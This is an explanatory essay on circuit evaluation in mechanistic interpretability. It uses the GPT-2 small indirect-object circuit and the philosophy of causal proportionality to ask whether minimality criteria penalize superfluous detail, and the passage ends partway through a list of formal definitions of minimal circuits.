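# Minimality in circuit evaluation: does it penalize superfluous detail?

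## Circuits, ablation and the indirect-object task

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to recover the algorithm it uses to produce its outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the field looks for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers think produces one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

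Researchers often require a circuit to be minimal, meaning that it should contain no parts irrelevant to the behaviour. But a circuit made up entirely of relevant parts may still describe them in more detail than is needed to explain the behaviour. Whether minimality penalizes this extra detail depends on what counts as a part, how researchers remove parts, and how closely the remainder has to match the full network.

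### The network as a graph

Most circuit research studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to them. This running sum is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat it as the channel through which all layers pass information to one another.

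Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles one token at a time. A head gives a weight to each token up to the current one (it "attends" to those with high weight), takes information from the residual stream at those tokens, and adds a transformed version to the residual stream at the current token. Heads in the same layer work independently, and their outputs add up. Each neuron in the MLP computes a number from the residual stream, and the layer adds back a vector scaled by that number. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

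Researchers represent such a network as a computational graph. The nodes are units of computation, and an edge joins two nodes when one reads the other's output. Since every component writes to a stream that all later components read, an edge can span many layers. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph.

Researchers must choose what counts as a node, because nothing in the network dictates it. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe researchers making this choice before they run any experiment. A node may be a whole attention head or MLP layer, or a single neuron, and researchers may split it further by token position. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, has a setting that switches between whole components and individual neurons. Some researchers prefer to use features, which are human-interpretable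 properties of the input that the network encodes. Rai and colleagues recount that the earliest definition of a circuit connected features, and that later studies extended the term to heads and other components.

### Removing a node

To learn what a node contributes, researchers ablate it. They run the network and overwrite the node's activation, the value it computes, with one that lacks the task-relevant information. They have to substitute some value because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Three replacements are common.

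Zero ablation simply replaces a node's activation with zeros, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Mean ablation uses the node's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on some other input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that under either of these two methods, the node loses the information that varies across the reference inputs and keeps whatever is constant. If every reference sentence calls for a name, the ablated node can still signal that a name is due, but not which one. Resampling also has the advantage that the network produces the substituted value on some input, which may not be true of an average.

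The choice of ablation can decide whether a connection counts as irrelevant. Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge supplies only token positions. Zero ablation removes that information and makes the output wrong, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation leaves the edge's value unchanged, because positions are the same in every input, so the edge is dispensable. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task.

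Scores also depend on the ablation method. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the same circuits preserve 33 percent of the model's predictions when zeros replace everything else and 3 percent when resampled values do. The higher figure is partly an artefact. Zeroing also removes components that lower the predicted token's logit, so that logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

Ablation also makes a circuit runnable. Let M be the full model and C a circuit. Then C(x) is the logits that M produces on input x when every node outside C is ablated. Those nodes stay in place but carry uninformative values. M∖K is the model with a set of nodes K ablated, and C∖K is the model with both K and every node outside C ablated.

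### The indirect-object circuit

The minimality requirement, in the form later work adopted, comes from a study of one grammatical task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads and 124 million parameters (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026). They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

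Their measure is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues defined a node as an attention head paired with a token position. They used mean ablation instead of zero ablation, partly because later nodes may rely on a node's average output as a constant offset. They averaged over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. These sentences have the same grammar but no repeated name, so they have no single plausible answer.

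Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It replaces a head's output with its value on a three-name sentence, but only along a chosen path, such as the direct route to the logits. If the logit difference changes markedly, the head matters along that path, and the next step is to search for the heads that influence it. The resulting circuit has 26 heads and includes 1.1 percent of all pairs of head and position. Wang and colleagues sort the heads into seven classes by function.

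| Class | Heads | Function in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Supply the same signal with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
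| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are ablated |

The count of 26 covers only attention heads, the components that Wang and colleagues chose to treat as candidates for the circuit. They left all the MLP layers running, so C(x) includes those layers in full. The MLP layers contribute to the task, since knocking out all of them after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, and the model then scores the wrong name higher.

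Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads unexpectedly. They ablated all three name movers at once to check for components they had missed, and the logit difference dropped by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. They kept the eight with the strongest effect that belonged to no other class, using a 2 percent cutoff that they describe as arbitrary. They guessed that the heads compensate because the model was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

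Compensation after ablation also occurs in other tasks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that during factual recall, ablating one attention layer leads another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by subtraction. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit difference, and ablating it lowers that difference by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

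Wang and colleagues describe the backup heads as taking on their role only once the name movers are gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the picture of a switch. Instead of deleting two of the name movers, they shifted their activations by degrees, from the normal value (λ = 1) to the value on the same sentence with the two names exchanged (λ = −1), and measured the contribution E of each later head along the way. For seven of the ten heads that the change could reach, including five that they list as backups, the contribution followed

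E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is a baseline and the slope γ is negative. As the name movers' signal weakens, these heads contribute more, in proportion and without a threshold. The data establish a smooth response more firmly than a strictly straight one, but either speaks against a switch. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belongs to a negative name mover, and the backup heads' slopes run from −0.13 to nearly zero. On this account much of the recovery after an ablation comes from weakened opposition, with the replacements adding less.

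Backup heads make it harder to judge whether a head is irrelevant. Ablating a backup head in the intact model may change very little, but the same head can matter a good deal once the name movers have been ablated.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. All three use F(C), the average logit difference over the task's sentences when the circuit C runs alone. For the full model M, F(M) = 3.56.

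The gap |F(M) − F(C)| measures faithfulness and is small for a good circuit. The 26-head circuit has a gap of 0.46 and recovers 87 percent of the model's performance.

That percentage depends on the way of measuring it. Miller and colleagues re-evaluated the circuit by ablating edges instead of nodes, which fits a circuit defined by its edges better, and the median score rose well above 100 percent. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating at every token position. Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence, so a good average conceals many sentences on which the circuit and the model disagree. Later studies often use a different formula as well. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes the indirect-object task as one of the most studied in the field, define faithfulness as

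(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

where ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. The subtraction keeps a circuit from getting credit for performance that survives without any of its nodes.

High faithfulness does not show that a circuit contains everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, that do the same job, and succeeds if either of them works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, yet it is half the story. Completeness addresses this. It requires that for every set of nodes K ⊆ C, the incompleteness score

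|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

be small, so that circuit and model remain alike under the same damage. In the example, choosing K = C₁ exposes the fault: the circuit has nothing left, while the model carries on with C₂. With K empty the score is just the faithfulness gap, so completeness includes faithfulness as a special case.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "complete" in a weaker sense in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They call a circuit complete if ablating all of it leaves the model no better than ablating everything, which corresponds to the single case K = C.

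A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. They then built K greedily, adding one head at a time to maximize the score, and found sets scoring up to 3.09. This is 87 percent of the original logit difference, which matches the faithfulness figure only by coincidence. One of these sets combines two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, a mixture with no obvious meaning. Since C∖K and M∖K differ only in whether the nodes outside C are active, a score that large means that heads outside the circuit have a strong effect once those in K are removed. The circuit is therefore incomplete by Wang and colleagues' own standard, as they acknowledge.

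The same study shows that faithfulness by itself is not enough to judge a circuit. Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head "naïve" circuit that omits the backup heads, the negative heads and some others. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it looks better on faithfulness and size alone. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads shows that it is incomplete, because the damaged model then does much better than the damaged circuit. Greedy search, the harshest test, does not distinguish the two circuits, since both reach similarly high scores.

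Later researchers kept many of these methods. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) study models about thirty times larger and also use mean ablation to knock out heads. They find heads that write against the label the model saw most recently, and classify them as negative heads, as defined in the 2022 study.

The entire model, taken as its own circuit, satisfies both faithfulness and completeness perfectly, because every gap is zero when C = M. The remaining criterion, minimality, is meant to exclude this answer by requiring that a circuit contain no node irrelevant to the task. Wang and colleagues check minimality one head at a time.

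## Two kinds of superfluous detail: irrelevant parts and over-fine variables

Removing heads one at a time can reveal a head that the task does not need, but not surplus detail inside a head that it does need, because each head is kept or removed whole. Philosophers of causation worked on both problems, mostly separately, decades before anyone looked for circuits in language models. J. L. Mackie wrote about conditions that contain irrelevant parts, and Stephen Yablo about causes described more specifically than the effect warrants.

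### Conditions without redundant parts

Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) begins with a house fire that investigators blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for the fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. Nor was it sufficient, since the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby. The short-circuit, the flammable material and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler were sufficient together. No two of these conditions would have produced the fire without the third. Mackie calls such a combination a minimal sufficient condition, meaning one that contains no redundant factors.

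*Causal minimality in the Boolean approach to causal inference* formally defines a conjunction of factors that suffices for an effect as minimal if no proper subset of those factors also suffices. If the investigators had added the colour of the front door to their list, the list would still be sufficient but no longer minimal. The remedy would be to prune the door's colour from the list, which leaves the remaining items unchanged.

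An effect can have several minimal sufficient conditions. A factor may therefore be non-redundant within its own condition and still be replaceable, because another factor could combine with the same background to produce the same effect. The model with two duplicate circuits, C₁ and C₂, is an example. If neither circuit has spare nodes, each is a minimal sufficient condition for the right answer, and neither is necessary. A circuit can therefore be minimal in Mackie's sense and still be incomplete. In 2008, Michael Baumgartner criticized this minimality requirement as too weak, and some methods of causal inference now use a stronger criterion, still based on deletion, that also removes redundant alternatives from the list of conditions.

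Mackie noticed that the result depends on how finely one divides the factors. A rough experiment in which subjects either drink wine or abstain can establish that drinking wine causes intoxication, and in that experiment the wine is non-redundant. A more exact experiment that introduces the ingredients separately would show that only the alcohol is non-redundant. Mackie accepts both findings, each in its own context, and adds in a footnote that a condition can be minimally sufficient under one degree of analysis and not under another. Similarly, an attention head may pass a minimality test as a whole even if most of what it computes is irrelevant to the task.

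Another of Mackie's distinctions applies to causes that vary in magnitude, as activations do. A full account of such a cause must identify all the factors on which the effect depends and the law by which it depends on them. Varying one factor while holding the others constant only identifies the factors. Ablating nodes one at a time is the same type of procedure, so it identifies which nodes matter but doesn't reveal surplus detail within a node, which shows up only in the law.

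### Causes at the right level of detail

Yablo's best-known example concerns Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say that the target's red colour caused the peck than that its scarlet colour did. In 1992 Yablo described the red colour as more proportional to the effect. Unlike the list of fire conditions, scarlet has no separate ingredient to remove, because it is a way of being red rather than redness with something added.

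Yablo makes this exact by distinguishing several events that occur at the same place and time. In Touborg's (2022) version, from *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, one event is essentially the presentation of a scarlet object, and would not have occurred if the object had been crimson. Another is essentially the presentation of a red object of any shade, and a third is essentially the presentation of a coloured object of any colour. An event x⁻ is a weakening of x if the conditions for it to occur are strictly less demanding than those for x, and an event x⁺ is a strengthening of x if they are strictly more demanding. The red event is therefore a weakening of the scarlet event and a strengthening of the coloured event.

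A cause x is proportional to an effect y if x is both required and enough for y:

- x is **required** for y if and only if, for every weakening x⁻ of x, had x⁻ occurred without x, y would not have occurred.
- x is **enough** for y if and only if, for every strengthening x⁺ of x, had x occurred without x⁺, y would still have occurred.

Yablo originally counted x as "enough" for y if no strengthening of x is required for y. The simpler wording is slightly more demanding, but Touborg knows of no case where the difference matters.

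Being scarlet is enough for the peck, since Sophie would have pecked at any scarlet object. But it is not required, because she would also have pecked at another shade of red, such as crimson. Being coloured is not enough, because she would not have pecked at a blue object. Being red is both enough and required. Only the "required" condition penalizes superfluous detail, while the "enough" condition guards against losing detail that matters.

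Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with a disproportionate causal claim. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* distinguishes the views that such a claim is false, that it is true but a poorer explanation, and that it is merely misleading to assert. Yablo wrote only that the more proportional of two candidate causes is normally preferable, not that causation requires proportionality. Circuit research needs only the second view. That the activations in a name mover head cause the output is not in dispute, but citing all of them may not be the best explanation of why the model chose "Mary".

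James Woodward developed proportionality within interventionism, the theory that one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change from outside that affects the second variable only through the first. By this standard, scarlet does cause the peck, because replacing the scarlet target with a blue one would prevent it. In *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward objects that the claim is overly specific and leaves out that Sophie would have pecked at other reds too.

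That complaint is about missing information as much as about excess, and Woodward's later position separates the two. In 2010 Woodward wanted changes in the cause to line up with changes in the effect, without irrelevant detail in the description of either. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* instead emphasizes how fully a claim represents the dependency relations relevant to the effect. A variable with a separate value for every shade correctly captures whether Sophie pecks at each one, but it needlessly distinguishes scarlet from crimson. Only the 2010 version counts that against the variable. Woodward now holds that proportionality can license coarse variables without requiring them.

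Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance identifies the superfluous detail more directly. Let E be an effect, X a coarse variable and Z a finer one. Z is irrelevant to E conditional on X if, once interventions have fixed the value of X, changes to Z that are compatible with that value make no difference to E. The exact shade is relevant to Sophie's behaviour, since a change from scarlet to blue stops her pecking. But once we fix whether the target is red, the shade makes no further difference. Ablating a node can reveal only unconditional irrelevance, so a node whose coarser content matters will be kept even if its finer detail is conditionally irrelevant.

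### Subsets and partitions

The two remedies are different mathematical operations. Let a description have variables V₁, …, Vₙ and the output be g(V₁, …, Vₙ).

Pruning keeps a subset of the variables, each with its full range of values, and removes the rest. It loses nothing if changing the removed variables never changes g.

Coarsening selects a partition, a sorting of values into groups, and treats all the values in a group as one. For a single variable Vᵢ, merging the values v and v′ loses nothing if

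g(v, r) = g(v′, r)

for every setting r of the other variables. Several variables can also merge into one. The partition then sorts their joint settings, and the new variable records only which group the joint setting belongs to.

Deleting a variable amounts to merging all its values into one group, so pruning is an extreme case of coarsening. A variable with four values allows 15 partitions, and pruning can reach only two of them, the one that keeps all four values apart and the one that merges them all. A node count drops only when all of a node's values are merged, so any of the other 13 partitions, such as one that reduces the node from four values to two, leaves the count unchanged.

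In practice a circuit only approximates the full model, so researchers replace "never changes g" with "changes g by less than some threshold". The contrast between subsets and partitions still holds, because a looser threshold lets them remove more nodes without making the remaining ones coarser.

### One computation, three verdicts

Woodward has another example that is closer to what networks compute. A platform collapses under any weight above 1,000 kilograms, and someone puts 1,600 kilograms on it. The exact weight is superfluous in explaining the collapse, because only whether it exceeds the threshold matters.

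In a smaller version, X takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the output is 1 when X ≥ 2 and 0 otherwise. X carries two bits of information, and the output depends on one of them. X can be stored in binary, as a high bit H and a low bit L with X = 2H + L. It can also be stored as A = H XOR L, which is 1 when the two bits differ, together with B = L.

| X | H | L | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
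| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose first that X is a single node. Replacing its value with the value from another randomly chosen input makes the output wrong half the time, and so does replacing it with zero. X is therefore indispensable, and it passes any minimality test that removes whole nodes, unless the test tolerates chance-level accuracy. The difference between 0 and 1 does not affect the output, nor does the difference between 2 and 3, but removing nodes cannot reveal this.

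Now let H and L be separate nodes, with the output equal to H. Ablating L doesn't change the output on any input, so pruning removes L and leaves a circuit of H alone. Pruning could not remove L when H and L were parts of the single node X.

With A and B as the nodes, the output is A XOR B. Resampling A while B keeps its true value makes the output wrong half the time, and so does resampling B while A keeps its true value. Both nodes are necessary, and the circuit contains them both. Neither is informative by itself. When A is 1, for example, X is either 1 or 2, and the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. (Nodes that cancel each other out cause a different difficulty, in which removing one does harm that removing both would not.)

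| Nodes | Nodes in the minimal circuit | Sparsity | States the circuit distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 percent | 4 |
| H and L | 1 | 50 percent | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 0 percent | 4 |

The function from X to the output is the same in every row. A reader who saw only the second column would think the computation takes twice as much machinery in the last row as in the others, and one who saw only the sparsity would think the middle row was the one with something superfluous. The two circuits of size one also differ in content, because one distinguishes four states and the other distinguishes two.

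There are three ways to divide the four values of X into two equal halves: H separates {0, 1} from {2, 3}, L separates {0, 2} from {1, 3}, and A separates {0, 3} from {1, 2}. Any two of these are enough to encode X, and the output depends on H. If H is one of the two nodes, pruning can discard the other, but if the nodes are L and A, it can discard neither. Whether minimality removes the surplus therefore depends on whether the nodes happen to carry relevant and irrelevant information separately.

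In each case, coarsening leaves one two-valued variable, which records whether X is at least 2. When X is one node, coarsening merges 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. When the nodes are H and L, it merges the two values of L, which amounts to deleting L. When the nodes are A and B, merging the values of either node separately would destroy the computation, so coarsening has to merge their joint settings, with one group for the settings in which A and B agree and another for those in which they differ.

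In this example, the coarsened variable is the same as the output, but only because the computation contains nothing else. If the output were 1 only when X ≥ 2 and a second node W was also active, the same grouping of X's values would still be correct, but the coarsened variable would not always equal the output.

The coding with A and B may look contrived, and a defender of minimality could fairly point out that minimality gives the correct result, since a network that stores the quantity this way needs both neurons to do the task. The mistake is to infer that the behaviour therefore needs two bits of information. To check that claim, a researcher has to test whether a coarser variable behaves as the neurons do, using causal abstraction.

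### Objections to proportionality

Proportionality might fill the gap that minimality leaves, but it has many critics. A common objection is that it rejects genuine causes. Everyone would say that drinking hemlock caused Socrates' death, but any other lethal poison would also have killed him, so by Yablo's definition the hemlock is not required. Touborg credits this example to Thomas Bontly and takes it further. "Drinking a lethal poison" is more proportional to the death than "drinking hemlock", and "doing something fatal" may be more proportional than either, although it explains almost nothing.

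Proportionality can also remove distinctions that an investigator wants to study. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Neither throw is required in Yablo's sense, because the less specific event "someone throws a rock" would have broken the window without either particular throw. Proportionality therefore favours "someone's throw" as the cause, which loses the difference between the actual cause and the backup. Similarly, a description of the indirect-object circuit that said only "some head copies the remaining name" would cover both name movers and backup name movers, but omit the distinction that made the backups interesting.

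Touborg answers by restricting Yablo's conditions, which range over all weakenings and strengthenings of an event, to a domain of events that the context supplies. If drinking a lethal poison is not in the domain, it cannot rule out drinking hemlock as a cause, and the ordinary claim stands. This preserves ordinary speech but makes proportionality depend on a prior choice of candidates, much as Mackie's minimality depends on a prior choice of factors. A researcher who cares about the difference between a head and its backup can put both in the domain, and then nothing requires treating them as one.

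Sober and Shapiro, in *Against proportionality*, give another argument against the requirement, based on the view that causal claims are contrastive. Such claims say that one thing rather than another caused one effect rather than another. It is true that the target's being scarlet rather than blue caused Sophie to peck rather than not peck, and mentioning scarlet does no harm. It is false that the target's being scarlet rather than crimson caused her to peck, but the fault is a bad contrast, not too much detail. Once the contrasts are explicit, a separate rule against specificity seems unnecessary. Sober and Shapiro use this argument against both the idea that proportionality is part of the meaning of causal claims and the idea that it is a norm for asserting them.

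Cei Maslen accepts the contrastive theory but still finds a use for proportionality. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* reports Maslen's view that a true causal claim can be defective because it leaves the hearer to guess the contrast or suggests a false one. Someone who hears that the bolt's sudden snapping brought down the bridge will suppose that a gradual snapping would not have. The more general claim, that the bolt's snapping brought down the bridge, is better because it makes the right contrast clear. But Maslen's reply defends only half of the proportionality requirement, since it gives no reason to avoid claims that are too general.

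The contrastive theory fits ablation well because every ablation supplies a contrast, the value that the researcher substitutes. In the four-valued example, replacing X = 3 with 2 has no effect, but replacing it with 0 changes the output. If X were 2 or 3 in every reference input, resample ablation would make X look entirely irrelevant. Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer, in which resampling left the positional edge unchanged, is an example. Coarsening is still necessary, and contrasts supply the evidence for it, since two values belong in the same group exactly when swapping one for the other never changes the output. Averaging over many substitutions hides which values belong together. The 50 percent error rate for X combines substitutions that always change the output with substitutions that never do.

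A deeper difficulty is that an interventionist can compare explanations only after someone has decided which variables to use. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that the theory constrains this choice too little. Suppose the cause is a variable with just two values, scarlet and one particular blue. Sophie pecks at the scarlet and not at the blue, so every change in the variable lines up with a change in the effect, and the variable is as proportional as "red or not red". The theory then gives no reason to prefer the higher-level description. An interventionist could respond by requiring the variable to cover every circumstance in which Sophie would peck. But if she also pecks when someone tickles her or offers her food, the best explanation becomes that she was shown something red, or tickled, or offered food, which is so general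 that it is close to empty.

*Proportionality in Causation, Part I* gives a general recipe for overshooting that doesn't depend on odd facts about pigeons. The recipe uses "or" to join any cause with any later step on the way to its effect. For example, a thrown rock shatters a window, but the window would also have shattered if the rock had hit it without being thrown. So "the rock was thrown or hit the window" disqualifies "the rock was thrown" as a proportional cause.

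Yablo's later answer was that proportionality trades off against naturalness, so a gerrymandered cause loses even if it fits the effect perfectly. David Lewis's work suggests another option, which is to ban disjunctive events. Both need an account of what makes an event unnatural or disjunctive, which is hard to give. Woodward's emphasis on complete dependency relations deals with the variable that has only scarlet and blue as values, because that variable leaves out most of what Sophie would do.

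The first half of the dilemma is less troublesome in a trained network, because the task's inputs fix which values an activation takes, and a researcher who considered only two convenient ones would be discarding data. The second half is still a problem. The coarsest variable that predicts the output perfectly is the output itself, and an explanation that cites it is empty. Researchers can block such explanations by requiring that each coarse variable be computed from the activation of one particular node. But this requirement also excludes the correct merger in the coding with A and B, which needs two nodes at once. Researchers therefore still have to decide which mergers to allow, and neither proportionality nor minimality determines which.

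Some philosophers have doubted that leaving out detail is a virtue. Mechanists, who hold that explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts and activities that produce it, have a reputation for believing that more detail always makes an explanation better. On that view, the four-valued X would need no coarsening, because its extra distinctions are real features of the mechanism. Carl Craver and David Kaplan, both mechanists, reject this reputation in *Are More Details Better?* They hold that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast being explained, such as why Sophie pecked rather than not pecking. The low bit of X would then be irrelevant to why the output is 1 rather than 0, but could well be relevant to some other behaviour of the same network.

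This brings the mechanist position close to proportionality, and makes it depend on a standard for what is relevant within a part as well as for which parts are relevant. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) doubts that mechanists have such a standard. Franklin-Hall combines the most promising mechanist proposals into three principles, about causation, parts and explanatory level, and argues that none of them has yet been adequately spelled out. The missing standards for parts and levels matter most here, because "include only relevant parts" can't be applied to the four-valued example until someone has decided whether the parts are X, or H and L, or A and B.

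Franklin-Hall's *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation* proposes a standard that does not count parts. It holds that the best explanation delivers the most for its cost. An explanation costs less the more abstract it is, meaning roughly the more possible situations the cited cause would cover, and it delivers more the more robust it makes the effect. For the four-valued variable, "X is 3" covers one of the four cases and "X is at least 2" covers two. Both guarantee an output of 1, so the coarser statement is more abstract and equally effective. Its advantage is the same however a network stores X, whereas a penalty per node would be twice as large for the coding with A and B as for the coding with X alone.

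## The minimality test and its stronger forms

To judge whether a node is irrelevant, Wang and colleagues had to allow for backup heads, which may do almost nothing until other heads are gone. In their minimality test, the researcher may therefore ablate other nodes beforehand. A circuit C is minimal if, for every node v in C, there is some set K ⊆ C∖{v} for which the minimality score

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

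is high. In other words, once the nodes in K are gone, losing v as well makes a large difference. (The formula in the body of the paper leaves K out of the first term, but the reported scores include it.)

### A test of relevance

The model with two duplicate circuits, C₁ and C₂, shows why K is necessary. Suppose each is a chain in which every node is essential, and we test the circuit C₁ ∪ C₂. If K is empty, removing a node v from C₁ changes nothing, because C₂ still produces the behaviour. If K is C₂, the score becomes |F(C₁∖{v}) − F(C₁)|, which is large because the only remaining chain is broken. Nodes in C₂ pass in the same way with K = C₁. C₁ ∪ C₂ is therefore minimal, although half of it would produce the behaviour. If the model had ten copies of the chain, a circuit containing all ten would also be minimal, since K could contain the other nine.

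More generally, suppose v passes the test in a circuit C with some set K, and a researcher then adds a set of new nodes D. In the larger circuit, v passes with K ∪ D, because ablating D restores the comparison that v passed before. Adding nodes therefore cannot make an existing node fail, and the union of any two minimal circuits is also minimal, as long as the cutoff for a high score stays the same. A new node only has to make a difference in some setting to pass. The criterion tests whether each node is relevant but does not limit how many relevant nodes a circuit may contain.

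Wang and colleagues found a suitable K for each of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit. K was usually the rest of the head's own class, but some heads needed a more careful choice.

| Class | Nodes ablated beforehand (K) | Scores, as a percentage of the full model's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | None, or one or both of the other name movers | 6 to 10 |
| Negative name mover | The other negative head | 22 to 26 |
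| S-inhibition | The other three | 5 to 22 |
| Induction | The other three, or both negative heads | 7 to 32 |
| Duplicate token | The other two | 13 to 37 |
| Previous token | The other one | 12 to 27 |
| Backup name mover | Name movers, with other backup heads or with the negative heads | 1 to 12 |

Every head scored at least 1 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the circuit contains no irrelevant heads, although some contribute very little. The two lowest scores belong to backup heads. Removing either one last lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. Because the score is an absolute value, a head can also pass by lowering the logit difference. Removing a negative head raises the difference, and removing one of the name movers after the other two raises it from 1.91 to 2.11.

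These scores do not rank the heads by importance, because each head is scored with a different K. The test also favours passing, since one suitable K is enough to include a head, whereas rejecting it would mean ruling out about 34 million sets. The test did not determine the number of heads, 26, either. Wang and colleagues report that choosing different backup heads would not significantly change the circuit's behaviour.

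Wang and colleagues preferred a larger circuit to the 13-head naïve circuit because it did better on completeness, and they used minimality only to confirm that its extra heads do something. If minimality meant choosing the smallest circuit that is faithful enough, they would have chosen the naïve circuit, which has half as many heads and a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit.

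### Comparing edges with random edges

A score of 1 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary component would score. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made this objection and proposed a statistical test instead. Their nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and they remove edges rather than nodes. For an edge e in a circuit C, they measure

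δ(e, C) = the average over inputs of |s(C) − s(C without e)|,

where s is the score on the task, such as the logit difference.

The minimality test first measures δ, the effect of removing an edge, for edges assumed to be irrelevant. It adds a random path from input to output to the circuit, then removes one of the new edges. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of δ for irrelevant edges. The null hypothesis is that removing the tested edge e has a larger effect than removing a random edge more than 90 percent of the time. If this hypothesis is rejected, e counts as unnecessary, and a single unnecessary edge makes the circuit non-minimal.

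An edge fails the test only if there is strong enough evidence that it is superfluous, so it can pass simply because the evidence is too weak. Shi and colleagues also divide the significance level by the number of edges they test, a standard correction that prevents false alarms from accumulating. Rejecting an edge therefore takes stronger evidence in a circuit with many edges than in one with few.

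Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. The two from transformers compiled from known programs passed, as they should, and so did a circuit for continuing repeated sequences in a two-layer model. The indirect-object circuit failed, as did a GPT-2 small circuit for the "greater-than" task, in which the model has to complete a date range with a year later than the starting year. Shi and colleagues then deleted edges from these two circuits, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20 percent of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, without much loss of faithfulness. They give conflicting verdicts on the sixth circuit, which completes Python documentation. They list it as minimal in the main text, but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from random ones.

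The indirect-object circuit passes one minimality test and fails another. This may be partly because one tests nodes and the other tests edges, and a head can be relevant while some of its connections are not. But the tests also treat redundancy differently. Shi and colleagues remove each edge from an otherwise intact circuit, which corresponds to an empty K. In the model with two duplicate chains, every edge would fail their test. Some of the removable 20 percent may therefore be edges of backup heads, which do little until the name movers are removed.

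Edges that are individually dispensable may not be dispensable together. Each edge in C₁ ∪ C₂ can be removed if the rest stay, but removing all of them would leave nothing. Shi and colleagues' gradual deletion is therefore better evidence of surplus than the number of edges that individually fail the minimality test.

### Four definitions of a minimal circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate several things that "minimal" can mean. They start from a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness, written Φ. For example, Φ(C) might be true whenever the outputs of the circuit and the full model differ by less than a fidelity threshold. All four of their definitions require C to be faithful, and each adds a condition:

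- C is **quasi-minimal** if it contains at least one node whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- C is **locally minimal** if removing any single node makes it unfaithful.
- C is **subset-minimal** if no proper subset of C is faithful.
- C is **cardinally minimal** if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer nodes.

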